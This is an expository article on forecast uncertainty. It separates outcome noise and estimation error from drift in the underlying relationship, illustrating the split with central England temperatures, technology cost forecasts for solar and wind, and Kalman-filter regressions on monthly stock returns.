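# Forecast uncertainty from changing relationships and from sampling noise

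## The parts of a forecast error

A statistical forecast applies a relationship estimated from past data to a later date. The relationship can be an average, such as the usual temperature of a place, a trend, or a regression coefficient (the amount by which one quantity tends to change when another changes by one unit). The forecast can be wrong because the data were too few or too noisy to estimate the relationship precisely, or because the relationship changed during the period the data cover or afterwards. The usual error bars on an estimate account only for the first source of error and assume that the relationship did not change.

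Temperatures in central England show how large the uncovered part can be. The Met Office's series for the region begins in 1659 and is the world's longest instrumental record of temperature. *2025 is double record breaker*, published by the Met Office, reported that 2025 was the warmest year in the series. Suppose that a forecaster at the start of 1991 had predicted the temperature in later years by averaging the thirty years from 1961 to 1990, which gives about 9.47 °C. *Changepoint Detection* (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the yearly values scatter around their underlying level with a variance of about 0.3, or a typical departure of 0.55 °C. A thirty-year average of such values has a standard error of 0.1 °C, so the forecast would have been 9.5 °C, give or take 0.1 °C. The older record gave little reason to doubt it. In the paper's best-fitting model, the temperature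 rose by only 0.002 °C a year between 1739 and 1987, and faster warming began around 1988.

The year 2025 averaged 11.23 °C, which was 1.76 °C above the 1961–1990 mean according to Met Office figures. A single year can be warm by chance, though a departure three times the usual scatter is rare. Chance affects a ten-year average much less, and for the UK as a whole the Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* (2026) gives a gap of 1.33 °C between 2016–2025 and 1961–1990. The comparison is rough because the UK is a larger area than central England, but the gap is about thirteen times the forecaster's standard error. Averaging all the years from 1739 to 1987 would have reduced the standard error to about 0.03 °C without bringing the forecast any closer.

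### Measures of spread and error

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance between its values and their mean. Squaring changes the units (degrees become squared degrees), so people usually quote the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical departure from the mean. When values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. When two sources of error are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Standard deviations don't add this way, so independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give a standard deviation of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

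A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, or how much the estimate would typically vary across repeated samples of the same size from the same unchanged source. The average of m independent observations, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m and standard error σ/√m. The climatologist Arnold Court applied this in *Climatic Normals as Predictors, Part 5* (1968) to the thirty-year averages that weather services publish as climate "normals". The standard error of such an average is only 0.18 times the standard deviation of a single year's value. Court thought this precision was much less important than the average's error as a forecast, because people mostly use climate averages to prepare for future conditions, for example to choose the size of a furnace or the crops to introduce in a region.

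Mean squared error measures what Court had in mind. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the value it is meant to match, here a value at a future date. It equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, which is how far the estimate is too high or too low on average. A standard error does not include bias, so an average of old data can vary little from sample to sample and still be far from the present value, as the central England average was.

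### Four parts and their sizes

Outcome noise is the random variation in the outcome that would remain even if the forecaster knew the current relationship exactly. In central England, it is the half-degree scatter of individual years. Estimation error, also called sampling noise or statistical error, is the error in the estimated relationship that comes from using a finite, noisy sample.

Drift is change in the relationship over time, and it causes two kinds of forecast error. Past drift is the error caused by change while the data were being collected, which leaves older observations describing an older relationship. Future drift is the error caused by further change between the last observation and the date being forecast.

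A small model makes it possible to put a size on each part. Let each observation y equal a mean μ plus noise e, and let the mean take a random step u from one period to the next:

y(t) = μ(t) + e(t), where e has variance σ²

μ(t) = μ(t−1) + u(t), where u has variance q

The noises and the steps all average zero and are independent of one another. Because the mean moves by independent random steps, it follows a random walk, and the drift variance, q, sets how fast it drifts. If q is zero, the mean never moves.

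At time T a forecaster averages the last m observations (the window) and uses the result as a forecast for h periods later (the horizon). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves four pieces:

error = e(T+h) + [μ(T+h) − μ(T)] + [μ(T) − average of the m past means] − [average of the m past noises]

The noise in the outcome, e(T+h), has variance σ². The estimation error, which is the average of the m past noises, has variance σ²/m. Between T and T+h the mean takes h steps, each with variance q, so future drift adds qh to the variance.

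Past drift enters the error as a weighted sum of the steps the mean took within the window. The most recent step, from T−1 to T, separates today's mean from the other m−1 means in the window, so its weight is (m−1)/m. The step before it separates today's mean from m−2 of the others, so its weight is (m−2)/m, and the weights continue down to 1/m for the oldest step. A window of three observations, for example, has two steps, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, so the variance from past drift is q(4/9 + 1/9), or 5q/9. In general, this variance is q/m² times the sum 1² + 2² + … + (m−1)². The sum equals (m−1)m(2m−1)/6, so the variance is q(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m), which is close to qm/3 for long windows.

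Adding the four parts gives the predictive variance, the total variance of the forecast error:

predictive variance = σ² + σ²/m + q(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m) + qh

The parts add without cross terms because each noise term and each step appears in only one of them. When q is zero, the formula reduces to σ²(1 + 1/m), which matches the pattern Court expected from a climate whose yearly values were random. In that unchanging case, a longer record always improves the forecast. When q is above zero, lengthening the window reduces one term and increases another.

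### A worked example

In one example, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 10, the drift variance q is 1, the window is 100 observations and the horizon is 12 periods. The mean typically moves by 1 each period, a tenth of the size of the noise, which is too small to notice on a chart of a few neighbouring observations.

| Part | Formula | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | σ² | 100 |
| Estimation error | σ²/m | 1 |
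| Past drift | q(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m) | 32.8 |
| Future drift | qh | 12 |
| Total | | 145.8 |

The forecaster quotes a standard error of 10/√100, or 1, for the mean. When the average is used to estimate today's mean, estimation error and past drift together give a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of √(1 + 32.8), or 5.8. When it is used to forecast the mean twelve periods ahead, future drift raises the typical error to √(1 + 32.8 + 12), or 6.8. An interval of two quoted standard errors either side of the average is supposed to contain the mean 95% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it will contain the mean twelve periods ahead about 23% of the time.

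In practice the forecaster would have to estimate σ from the same hundred observations. Changes in the mean add slightly to their scatter, so the estimate would be about 10.8 and the quoted standard error about 1.1. The usual calculation reflects the changing mean only through this small increase, and the actual error is nearly seven times the quoted standard error.

When the target is one future observation instead of the mean, outcome noise adds to the error variance, and the true spread is √145.8, or 12.1. A forecaster who ignores drift quotes √(100 + 1), or 10.05. This is too small by about a sixth, but a nominal 95% interval still covers roughly 90% of outcomes. The same drift distorts this error bar much less than the error bar on the mean, because outcome noise contributes a variance of 100 and drift contributes only 45.

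Drift therefore matters most when the target is an average or a relationship, such as the expected temperature over the life of a building, the long-run growth rate of an economy, or the effect of a treatment. Averaging over many future outcomes removes most of the outcome noise and leaves the drift. It also follows that a good record at forecasting single noisy outcomes is weak evidence that the forecaster has the underlying mean right.

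### When the mean moves steadily

A random walk is a relatively mild kind of change because its steps often cancel. In *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (2007), Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues worked out the error of a thirty-year climate normal when the mean moves in a straight line. With no trend, the mean squared error of the normal is 0.03σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, and all of it is estimation error. If the mean moves by 0.05σ a year, a rate they considered realistic for winter temperatures in parts of the western United States, the mean squared error is 0.56σ² at the end of the thirty years and 1.53σ² ten years later. The typical error is then more than 1.2σ, compared with 0.18σ without a trend, and is larger than the ordinary scatter of a single year.

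A thirty-year average describes the middle of its period, 14.5 years before the end. Ten years after the end, the mean has therefore been moving for 24.5 years, and at 0.05σ per year it has moved about 1.2σ. Under a steady trend, the past and future movements point the same way and add up before squaring, so the squared error grows with the square of the elapsed time, rather than in proportion to it as under a random walk. Livezey and colleagues stress that this kind of error is a bias.

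They also relaxed the assumption that the noise is independent from year to year. When warm years tend to follow warm years, thirty observations carry less information than thirty independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring years, estimation error triples to 0.09σ², which is still small compared with the error from the trend.

The same split appears in machine learning. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an upper bound on the error of learning from the most recent r samples, without assuming anything about how the distribution changes over time. The bound is the sum of a "statistical error", which falls as r grows, and a "drift error", which can rise because the added samples come from distributions further from the current one. An upper bound is not an exact variance, so it cannot supply figures like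 those in the table, but it shows that the trade-off between noise and age does not depend on assuming a random walk.

### What the split means for decisions

Each part of the error calls for a different response. More data of the same kind reduce estimation error, but data from further back also add error from past drift. A survey can avoid that added error by interviewing ten times as many people this month. In the worked example, extending the window from 100 to 400 observations halves the quoted standard error, from 1 to 0.5, but doubles the typical error for today's mean, from 5.8 to 11.5. The best window lies between using almost none of the data and using all of it, and its length depends on the ratio of noise to drift.

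Future drift does not depend on m, so more past data cannot reduce it. A forecaster can instead shorten the horizon, update more often, leave a wider margin, or find out why the relationship changes and forecast the cause.

Official forecasts of British productivity, the output per hour of work, depend on how much weight the forecaster gives to different past periods. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the financial crisis. The average over the decades before and after the crisis is 1.4%, or 1.0% with greater weight on the later decade, and growth since the pandemic has averaged 0.1%. In March 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, was assuming 1.25% for the medium term, after growth had repeatedly fallen short of its forecasts. Each of these averages accurately describes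 some part of the past, but choosing which one to carry forward is a judgement about drift, and measuring any single decade more precisely would not settle it.

A wrong functional form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, is another source of error outside the four parts. The statistician Rob Hyndman lists it with noise, parameter error and change in *Prediction intervals too narrow*. He notes that forecasters who use time-series models generally allow only for the random error term. In tests of exponential smoothing models, which weight recent observations most heavily, nominal 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the actual outcomes. Hyndman attributes the shortfall to the sources of uncertainty that the intervals leave out. The coverage figures alone are not enough to determine how much of it comes from drift and how much from poorly estimated parameters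 or badly chosen models.

### Measuring drift and modelling it

A forecaster can calculate estimation error from the sample, given some assumption about the noise, but drift is harder to measure. The worked example supplied q, whereas a real forecaster sees only the observations, in which noise of size 10 obscures steps of size 1. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) describes the same problem in a more general setting, where the window that best balances bias against random error depends on the unknown size of the shift. Whether past data can reveal how much a relationship is moving is therefore a separate question.

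Knowing how large the drift is would not show that a model with drift forecasts better. Such a model has more to estimate, including q, and the extra estimation error can outweigh the benefit of allowing for change. A crude precaution such as a shorter window, meanwhile, may improve forecasts even when nobody can say how large the drift is. The economist Barbara Rossi argues for keeping the two matters separate. *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) documents that instabilities are widespread in economic series, yet a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Approaches to changing relationships differ on whether a forecaster can measure drift from the data at hand and on whether allowing for it improves forecasts.

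## The case for treating relationships as stable

A forecaster who assumes that a relationship is constant can use all the data and has to account only for outcome noise and estimation error. Few relationships are exactly constant, but the argument for the assumption is that short records cannot support a more complicated model, because noise alone produces apparent changes of trend.

The price of solar modules (the panels alone, without installation) shows how easily noise can look like a change in the underlying rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year, with single years typically departing from that rate by 15 percentage points. A five-year average of such changes has a standard error of 0.15/√5, or nearly 7 points. Two successive five-year averages will therefore typically differ by 9 or 10 points,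 even if the underlying rate never changes. The decline will sometimes seem to stop or double in speed, and a forecaster who adjusts to each apparent change will mostly be responding to noise.

The extra estimation error in a more complicated model also matters in practice. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse when the data series are as short as most technology records.

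### A random walk with a constant trend rate

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. The generalised version holds that the cost of a technology changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, a constant percentage change becomes a constant step:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t), where n has variance K²

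The trend rate, μ, is the average yearly change. A value of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. The cost moves randomly, but the relationship does not change, because μ and K are fixed. A shock that raises the cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year, whereas a straight line fitted to the logarithms of past costs treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

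To forecast τ years ahead (τ is their symbol for the horizon), the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to get an estimated trend rate, μ̂, and extends the latest cost at that rate. The error is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(T+1) + … + n(T+τ)]

The bracket contains τ independent shocks, so its variance is K²τ. This is the outcome noise. The estimate μ̂ has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which gives a variance of K²τ²/m. The predictive variance is the sum:

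predictive variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. With 33 yearly changes, accumulated shocks contribute more error than the estimated trend rate until year 33. With five changes, the trend rate contributes more from the sixth year.

The forecaster also has to estimate K. Farmer and Lafond divide each forecast error by the estimated K, so that they can pool volatile technologies with steady ones. An estimate of K from a few changes is sometimes far too small, which inflates the ratio. For normally distributed shocks, the expected squared ratio is

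(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor in front is 2 for m = 5, 1.15 for m = 16 and 1.07 for m = 33. The formula does not include the trend rate or the noise of any particular technology, so the same prediction applies to all of them, and many short series can be pooled for a test that no single series could provide.

### The backtest on 53 technologies

The data cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For every possible starting year in each series, they estimated the trend rate from the five most recent changes and forecast every later year on record. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. A five-change window discards most of the data, but many series are only 15 or 20 years long, and a longer window would have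 left far fewer forecasts to check.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value. The authors attributed the gap to autocorrelation, a tendency for changes in neighbouring years to resemble each other. They replaced each independent shock with v(t) + θv(t−1), so that a fraction θ of one year's surprise carries over into the next. At long horizons this multiplies the error variance by about (1+θ)²/(1+θ²). They chose θ = 0.63, which best matched the observed errors and gives a factor of 1.9.

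Because the forecasts overlap, their errors are not independent. The observed errors were therefore compared with errors from the same procedure run on simulated data sets of the same shape. Their distribution was consistent with θ = 0.63 and inconsistent with both zero and 0.25, the value estimated directly from the cost series.

The data should show some autocorrelation because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. Averaging a continuously moving random walk produces a θ of about 0.27 even when the underlying shocks are independent. The mean estimate across the technologies, excluding eight unreliable ones, was also 0.27. Averaging could therefore explain the autocorrelation seen in the series, but not a θ as high as 0.63.

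Farmer and Lafond also varied the window length, m. The errors fell as m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they should with constant parameters. If trend rates changed quickly, the errors should start to rise beyond some window length. Farmer and Lafond took this as evidence of stability and concluded that the largest available window was best. The pattern continued up to m = 35, but fewer than a third of the technologies have records long enough to go beyond 16, and only five remained at 35.

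The choice of technologies favours this result somewhat. The authors tested for a significant decline in cost over each full record, including the years they later forecast. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which declines would last. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a strong sample bias because the series come from published examples of falling costs. Even in this sample, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slower than forecast, although the forecast bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

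### Solar modules from 2013 to 2030

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used a trend rate of −0.10, yearly noise of 0.15 and all 33 past changes. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the 17 years to 2030, a trend of −0.10 per year lowers the logarithm of the price by 1.7, so the central forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars.

Without autocorrelation, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76. For the price not to fall, the forecast would have to be off by 1.7, which is 2.2 typical errors and has a probability of about 1%. With θ = 0.63, the typical error rises to 1.03 and the probability to 5%, the published figure. The 95% range for 2030 then runs from about $0.02 to $1.13.

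Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give a typical module cost of $0.26 per watt for 2023, in 2020 dollars. The central forecast for that year was about $0.34 in the same dollars. The central forecast for 2025 was also about $0.34, in 2025 dollars. Module prices in Europe reached record lows that year, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, an International Renewable Energy Agency report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026). High-efficiency modules sold for $0.15 and bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, for $0.27. Both prices are well inside the 95% range for 2025, about $0.07 to $1.67 in 2025 dollars.

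That range spans a factor of about 25, so prices could easily land inside it. The claim that prices would fall could more easily have been wrong, but it looks likely to hold, because a high-efficiency module would have to become more than seven times as expensive by 2030 to return to its 2013 price in real terms.

It is less clear whether the trend rate itself has changed. Dardour and colleagues attribute the 2025 prices to oversupply and excess stock, with some Chinese manufacturers selling below cost. They say prices had reached a floor by the end of that year and rose in early 2026. A temporary glut followed by a recovery, or even a few years of flat prices, would fit a constant trend rate with large shocks. Joining data from different sources can also make the rate appear to change. The long series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and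 uses European benchmark prices from 2010.

Solar is a single case, and the method's record on other technologies is mixed. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts made from various past years for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Models that extrapolated from time or from production came closer than expert judgements did, and their ranges included the observed costs more often. However, all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The 53-technology backtest had the opposite bias at long horizons, so it is hard to argue that trends generally fade or generally accelerate. The errors for the six technologies may also share a cause, because the costs were all observed in the same year. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed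 within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with the Farmer–Lafond method.

### What a moving trend rate would add

Suppose now that the trend rate takes a random step each year, with variance q. A step in the first year after the forecast changes the growth of all τ years, a step in the second year changes τ−1 of them, and the last step changes only one. The variance from future drift is therefore q(1² + 2² + … + τ²), which equals

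qτ(τ+1)(2τ+1)/6, or roughly qτ³/3

Doubling the forecast horizon doubles the variance from accumulated shocks, quadruples the variance from estimating the trend rate, and multiplies the variance from changes in the trend rate by nearly eight. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge in a footnote that plausible models with a varying trend rate have squared errors that grow faster than the square of the horizon.

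Past drift adds a variance of qτ²(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m). This is the variance it adds to the average of a wandering mean, multiplied by τ² because the forecast extends the estimated rate over τ years. It therefore grows in proportion to τ², as the variance from estimation error does.

The table applies this to the solar forecast, without autocorrelation. It assumes the trend rate typically changes by one percentage point a year (q = 0.0001), which is a fifteenth of the yearly noise.

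| Source of variance | 5 years ahead | 17 years ahead | 33 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated shocks | 0.113 | 0.383 | 0.743 |
| Error in the estimated trend rate | 0.017 | 0.197 | 0.743 |
| Past drift | 0.026 | 0.304 | 1.144 |
| Future drift | 0.006 | 0.179 | 1.253 |
| Total | 0.161 | 1.062 | 3.882 |

Drift accounts for a fifth of the variance at five years and almost half at 17 years, when the typical error is √1.062, or 1.03. Autocorrelation of 0.63 produces the same typical error, so the chance of no price fall by 2030 is again 5%. One forecast at one horizon is therefore not enough to tell whether the error comes from drift or autocorrelation.

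### Whether the fitted parameter hides change

A parameter chosen to match past errors also reflects anything that made those errors larger, including changes in the trend rate. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they did not model several clear structural breaks in their data, and that "their effect on forecast errors is included in the empirical analysis". In their view, such breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

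The pattern of errors across horizons gives some support to treating relationships as stable. Autocorrelation widens errors by a similar factor at most horizons, whereas drift widens them mainly at long ones. If drift alone had doubled the squared errors at 20 years in the backtest, it would have added only about 25% at five years and 5% at one year. The observed errors already exceeded the formula's predictions at short horizons and then grew in parallel with them. Rapid drift in trend rates is therefore a poor explanation for most of the gap.

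The backtest could still have missed slow drift because it used short windows. With a five-year window (m = 5), steps in the trend rate a fifteenth the size of the noise raise the squared error 17 years ahead by about 13%. With m = 33, as in the solar forecast, the same steps raise it by 83%, because the average includes much older trend rates. A correction fitted to five-year windows may therefore not carry over to a 33-year window.

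Similarly, if errors fall as the window lengthens to m = 16, that is good evidence against fast change but little evidence about slow change. At a ten-year horizon, the expected squared ratio falls from 60 with m = 5 to 19 with m = 16 if the parameters are constant, and from 64 to 23 with the slow drift just described. Much of the decline comes from the factor (m−1)/(m−3), which shrinks as the estimate of K improves, whether or not the trend rate is stable. With this amount of drift, lengthening the window would keep reducing the error in the estimated trend rate until about 26 years.

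Allowing for drift makes little difference to some decisions. If θ is 0.25, as the cost series suggest, and the trend rate also drifts by one point a year, the chance that solar modules will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 rises from the published 5% to about 7%. A buyer who only needs to know whether prices will fall can ignore that increase. Someone planning 33 years ahead needs to account for drift, because it raises the typical error in the table from 1.2 to almost 2 in the logarithm of the price, and an error of 2 is a factor of more than seven in the price itself.

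### Choosing which relationship to hold constant

A trend rate can also change for reasons a forecaster can anticipate. An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. In its usual form, known as Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. If production speeds up or slows down, the yearly rate of cost decline changes even though the relationship between cost and cumulative production stays the same.

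Lafond and colleagues derived the error variance for this model and tested it on 51 technologies. Writing X for the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production and σ² for the variance of the yearly shocks, they obtained

σ²[τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

When production grows at a constant rate, the second term becomes τ²/m and the formula matches the earlier one. Production in the data grew fairly steadily, and the two methods gave similar errors, even though the experience-curve forecasts took future production as known. This result shows that the earlier findings do not depend on using time as the predictor, but it is not an independent test because it uses almost the same data.

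This time the authors took the autocorrelation parameter from the series instead of matching it to the forecast errors. The average was 0.19, and simulations with that value were compatible with the observed errors. Matching to the errors instead gave values around 0.4 that varied with the window and the maximum horizon, whereas a correctly specified model with constant parameters should give about the same value each time. They concluded that "some nonstationarity/misspecification is present", but their errors do not show whether the parameters change over time (nonstationarity) or the model is misspecified.

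The choice between forecasting solar costs from time and from production will matter more as solar power matures. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth in deployment has to slow before then. Extending the time trend gives a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law, which uses production, gives $12 to $15 under plausible deployment scenarios. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

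Wind power is a clearer case of a total cost whose trend changes even though the trends in its parts are stable. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have fluctuated without falling. As turbines become cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, and the overall decline slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a cost of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about $35. A single trend fitted to the total would miss the slowdown, and a forecaster looking only at the total might mistake it for a change in the underlying relationships.

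The right way to divide up a cost is not always obvious. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Different defensible assumptions about how learning spreads between regions, designs and cost components produced materially different projections, even with the same learning rate. The formula for the error variance does not include this uncertainty.

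A smooth cost record for one technology does not show the risk of a change that has not yet happened. Farmer and Lafond cite coal plants, whose costs fell until the trend reversed around 1980. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially. Pooling data from many technologies includes some of this risk in the error bars, because some of those technologies went through such changes during the period the data cover.

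## The case for relationships that change a little all the time

The solar calculation added drift to a forecast that assumed a constant trend rate. A forecaster can instead build drift into the model by letting each coefficient move a small random amount every period and revising the estimates as observations arrive. This suits relationships that many influences alter gradually or at unknown dates, because the forecaster does not have to identify or date the changes. Dangl and Halling (2011), in *Predictive Regressions with Time-Varying Coefficients*, list regulation, market sentiment, monetary policy and institutions as reasons the link between stock returns and their predictors might change. If the random movements have zero variance, the coefficients are constant, so the forecaster can compare the two versions on the same data.

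### A regression with moving coefficients

A regression predicts an outcome y from a list of predictors x, each multiplied by a coefficient. With θ standing for the list of coefficients, the model is

y(t) = x(t)'θ(t) + v(t), where v has variance V

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + w(t), where w has variance W

x'θ is the sum of each predictor multiplied by its coefficient. V is the variance of the outcome noise, and W is the drift variance. With several coefficients, W is a matrix of the variances of each coefficient's steps and the covariances between those steps.

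If the only predictor is the constant 1, the single coefficient is a mean, and the model is the wandering mean from the first worked example, with V = σ² and W = q. Lopes (2026) presents this version, called the local level model, as the simplest of the normal dynamic linear models.

### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard way to revise the estimates in such a model. At the end of each period, the forecaster has an estimate of the coefficients, θ̂, and the variance of its error, C.

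Then a period passes. The coefficients may have moved, but the steps average zero, so the estimate stays where it was. Its error variance grows from C to C + W. The forecast of the next outcome is x'θ̂, and its predictive variance is

Q = x'(C + W)x + V

The first term is uncertainty about the coefficients, scaled by the size of the predictors. The second is outcome noise.

When the outcome arrives, the forecaster calculates the surprise, e = y − x'θ̂, and moves the estimate by a fraction of it:

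new θ̂ = θ̂ + Ae, where A = (C + W)x/Q

For a single mean, A is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the mean divided by the total predictive variance. A is small when outcomes are very noisy, so one surprise hardly moves the estimate, and larger when the mean is poorly known or moves quickly. With several coefficients, a surprise changes the estimates more for those that are uncertain and whose predictors are large that period.

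The observation also reduces the uncertainty:

new C = (C + W) − AA'Q

The next cycle starts from this value. If an observation is missing, only the first step takes place, and C grows by W.

In the worked example, V is 100, W is 1, and the current estimate of the mean is 50, with variance C = 9.5. After one period, adding W raises the variance to 10.5, and adding the outcome noise of 100 gives a predictive variance of 110.5. If the outcome is 62, the surprise is 12. The fraction A is 10.5/110.5, or 0.095, so the estimate rises by 1.1 to 51.1. The variance falls by 9.5%, from 10.5 back to 9.5.

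The variance returns to its starting value because 9.5 is where the filter settles. Each period adds 1 to the variance and each observation removes 1. Setting the new C equal to the old one gives C² + WC − WV = 0, and the positive solution is

C = ½[√(W² + 4WV) − W]

which is close to √(WV) − W/2 when W is small compared with V. With W = 1 and V = 100, it gives 9.5. Without drift, C would be 100/n after n observations and would keep falling towards zero. With drift it stops at 9.5, however long the record.

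### What the filter's variance contains

Statistical software usually reports the square root of C as the standard error of the coefficient. In a model with constant coefficients that figure is pure estimation error. In a model with drift it is not, as the error in the estimate of a single mean shows when one cycle is written out:

error(t) = (1 − A)[error(t−1) − w(t)] + Av(t)

Each period adds new outcome noise, v, and new movement in the mean, w, and shrinks what remains from earlier periods to 1 − A times its size. Over all past periods, the noise adds up to a variance of A²V/[1 − (1−A)²], or 5.0, which is the estimation error. The movements add up to a variance of (1−A)²W/[1 − (1−A)²], or 4.5, which is the past drift.

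The table compares the filter with the 100-observation average in the original example, for a forecast 12 periods ahead.

| Part | Average of 100 observations | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 100 | 100 |
| Estimation error | 1 | 5.0 |
| Past drift | 32.8 | 4.5 |
| Future drift | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 145.8 | 121.5 |

The filter has five times the estimation error of the long average but only about a seventh of the past drift. The typical error in today's mean falls from 5.8 to 3.1. The forecaster using the filter also states a standard error of 3.1, whereas someone using the long average would have stated 1. Future drift is the same in both columns.

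A forecaster who mistakes C for sampling noise may add a separate allowance for past drift, which C already includes, or wrongly expect a longer record to reduce C. The figures in the table also assume that the forecaster knows W, which is hard to estimate from the data.

### Discount factors

With a dozen predictors, W has 78 separate variances and covariances, too many to estimate from most records. Forecasters often replace them all with a single number, the discount factor δ, by setting

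W = C(1−δ)/δ

so that C + W = C/δ. With δ = 1 the coefficients are constant. With monthly data and δ = 0.98, the variance grows by about 2% each month before the new observation reduces it.

The discount factor also sets how fast old data lose weight. When the only coefficient is a mean, an observation j periods old eventually has δ^j times the weight of the latest one. A two-year-old monthly observation counts 62% as much as the latest if δ is 0.98. It counts only 8% as much if δ is 0.90, according to *On the Sources of Uncertainty in Exchange Rate Predictability* (Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro, 2016). The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1−δ), so the effective sample is 50 months at 0.98 and 10 at 0.90. C settles at V(1−δ), the variance a plain average of 1/(1−δ) observations would have if the mean never moved. The worked example corresponds to δ = 0.905 and an effective sample of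 10.5 periods.

About half of this settled variance comes from past drift. If the mean drifts at the rate δ implies, the exact shares are δ/(1+δ) for past drift and 1/(1+δ) for estimation error.

Over a longer horizon, future drift catches up with C. If W stays fixed after the last observation, h periods add hW to the variance, and this equals C when

h = δ/(1−δ)

At δ = 0.98, that is 49 months. By then the uncertainty about the mean has doubled to 2C, and estimation error is only about a quarter of that total. This calculation holds W fixed. If a forecaster instead divides the variance by δ again for every future month, W grows, and the variance after ten years is 11.3C instead of 3.4C.

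The drawback of discounting is that it makes drift proportional to C. It assumes that the coefficients the forecaster knows least about move the most, and that all of them move faster early in the record, when the estimates are poor. If a predictor barely varies for several years, the data contain little information about its coefficient, and the assumed drift in that coefficient keeps growing. Dangl and Halling acknowledge that their discount factor makes high variability in the coefficients coincide with high estimation error, but they use it because it keeps the calculations manageable. A value of δ that forecasts well is therefore a useful setting for the filter but an indirect measure of how fast a relationship moves.

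### Monthly stock returns, 1937 to 2002

Dangl and Halling applied this model to monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from May 1937 to December 2002. They measured the returns in excess of a safe interest rate. The 13 predictors included the dividend yield, the earnings-to-price ratio, interest rates, inflation and the difference in valuation between stocks that respond strongly and weakly to the market. With a constant added, there are 16,383 possible combinations, and they estimated each one for several values of δ between 0.96 and 1. They considered the coefficients extremely unstable when δ is 0.96.

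They combined the forecasts by Bayesian model averaging. Every model began with the same probability. Each month, the procedure multiplied each model's probability by the likelihood it had assigned to the return that occurred, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. Models that had predicted well gained weight in the average.

The procedure splits the predictive variance of next month's return into four terms:

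- the expected outcome noise, V
- the expected value of x'(C + W)x, which Dangl and Halling call estimation uncertainty
- the spread of the forecasts across different sets of predictors
- the spread of the forecasts across different values of δ

Outcome noise was by far the largest term. Estimation uncertainty made up more than half of the rest in most periods. Uncertainty about which predictors to use rose during the oil shocks of the 1970s and around the Iraq–Kuwait war in 1990. The fourth term was generally small, except in the mid-1950s, the late 1980s and the early 1990s.

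The fourth term measures uncertainty about the speed of drift, though it is easily mistaken for the contribution of drift itself. If, given the data, a single value of δ had all the probability, the term would be zero, even if that value implied rapid change. The drift itself is in the second term, where C contains past drift and W is the drift expected over the next month. For a single mean at δ = 0.98, W makes up 2% of the second term, and past drift and estimation error make up roughly 49% each. The shares will differ for a regression with many predictors, but a chart of the four terms cannot show them because the decomposition does not split the second term into these parts.

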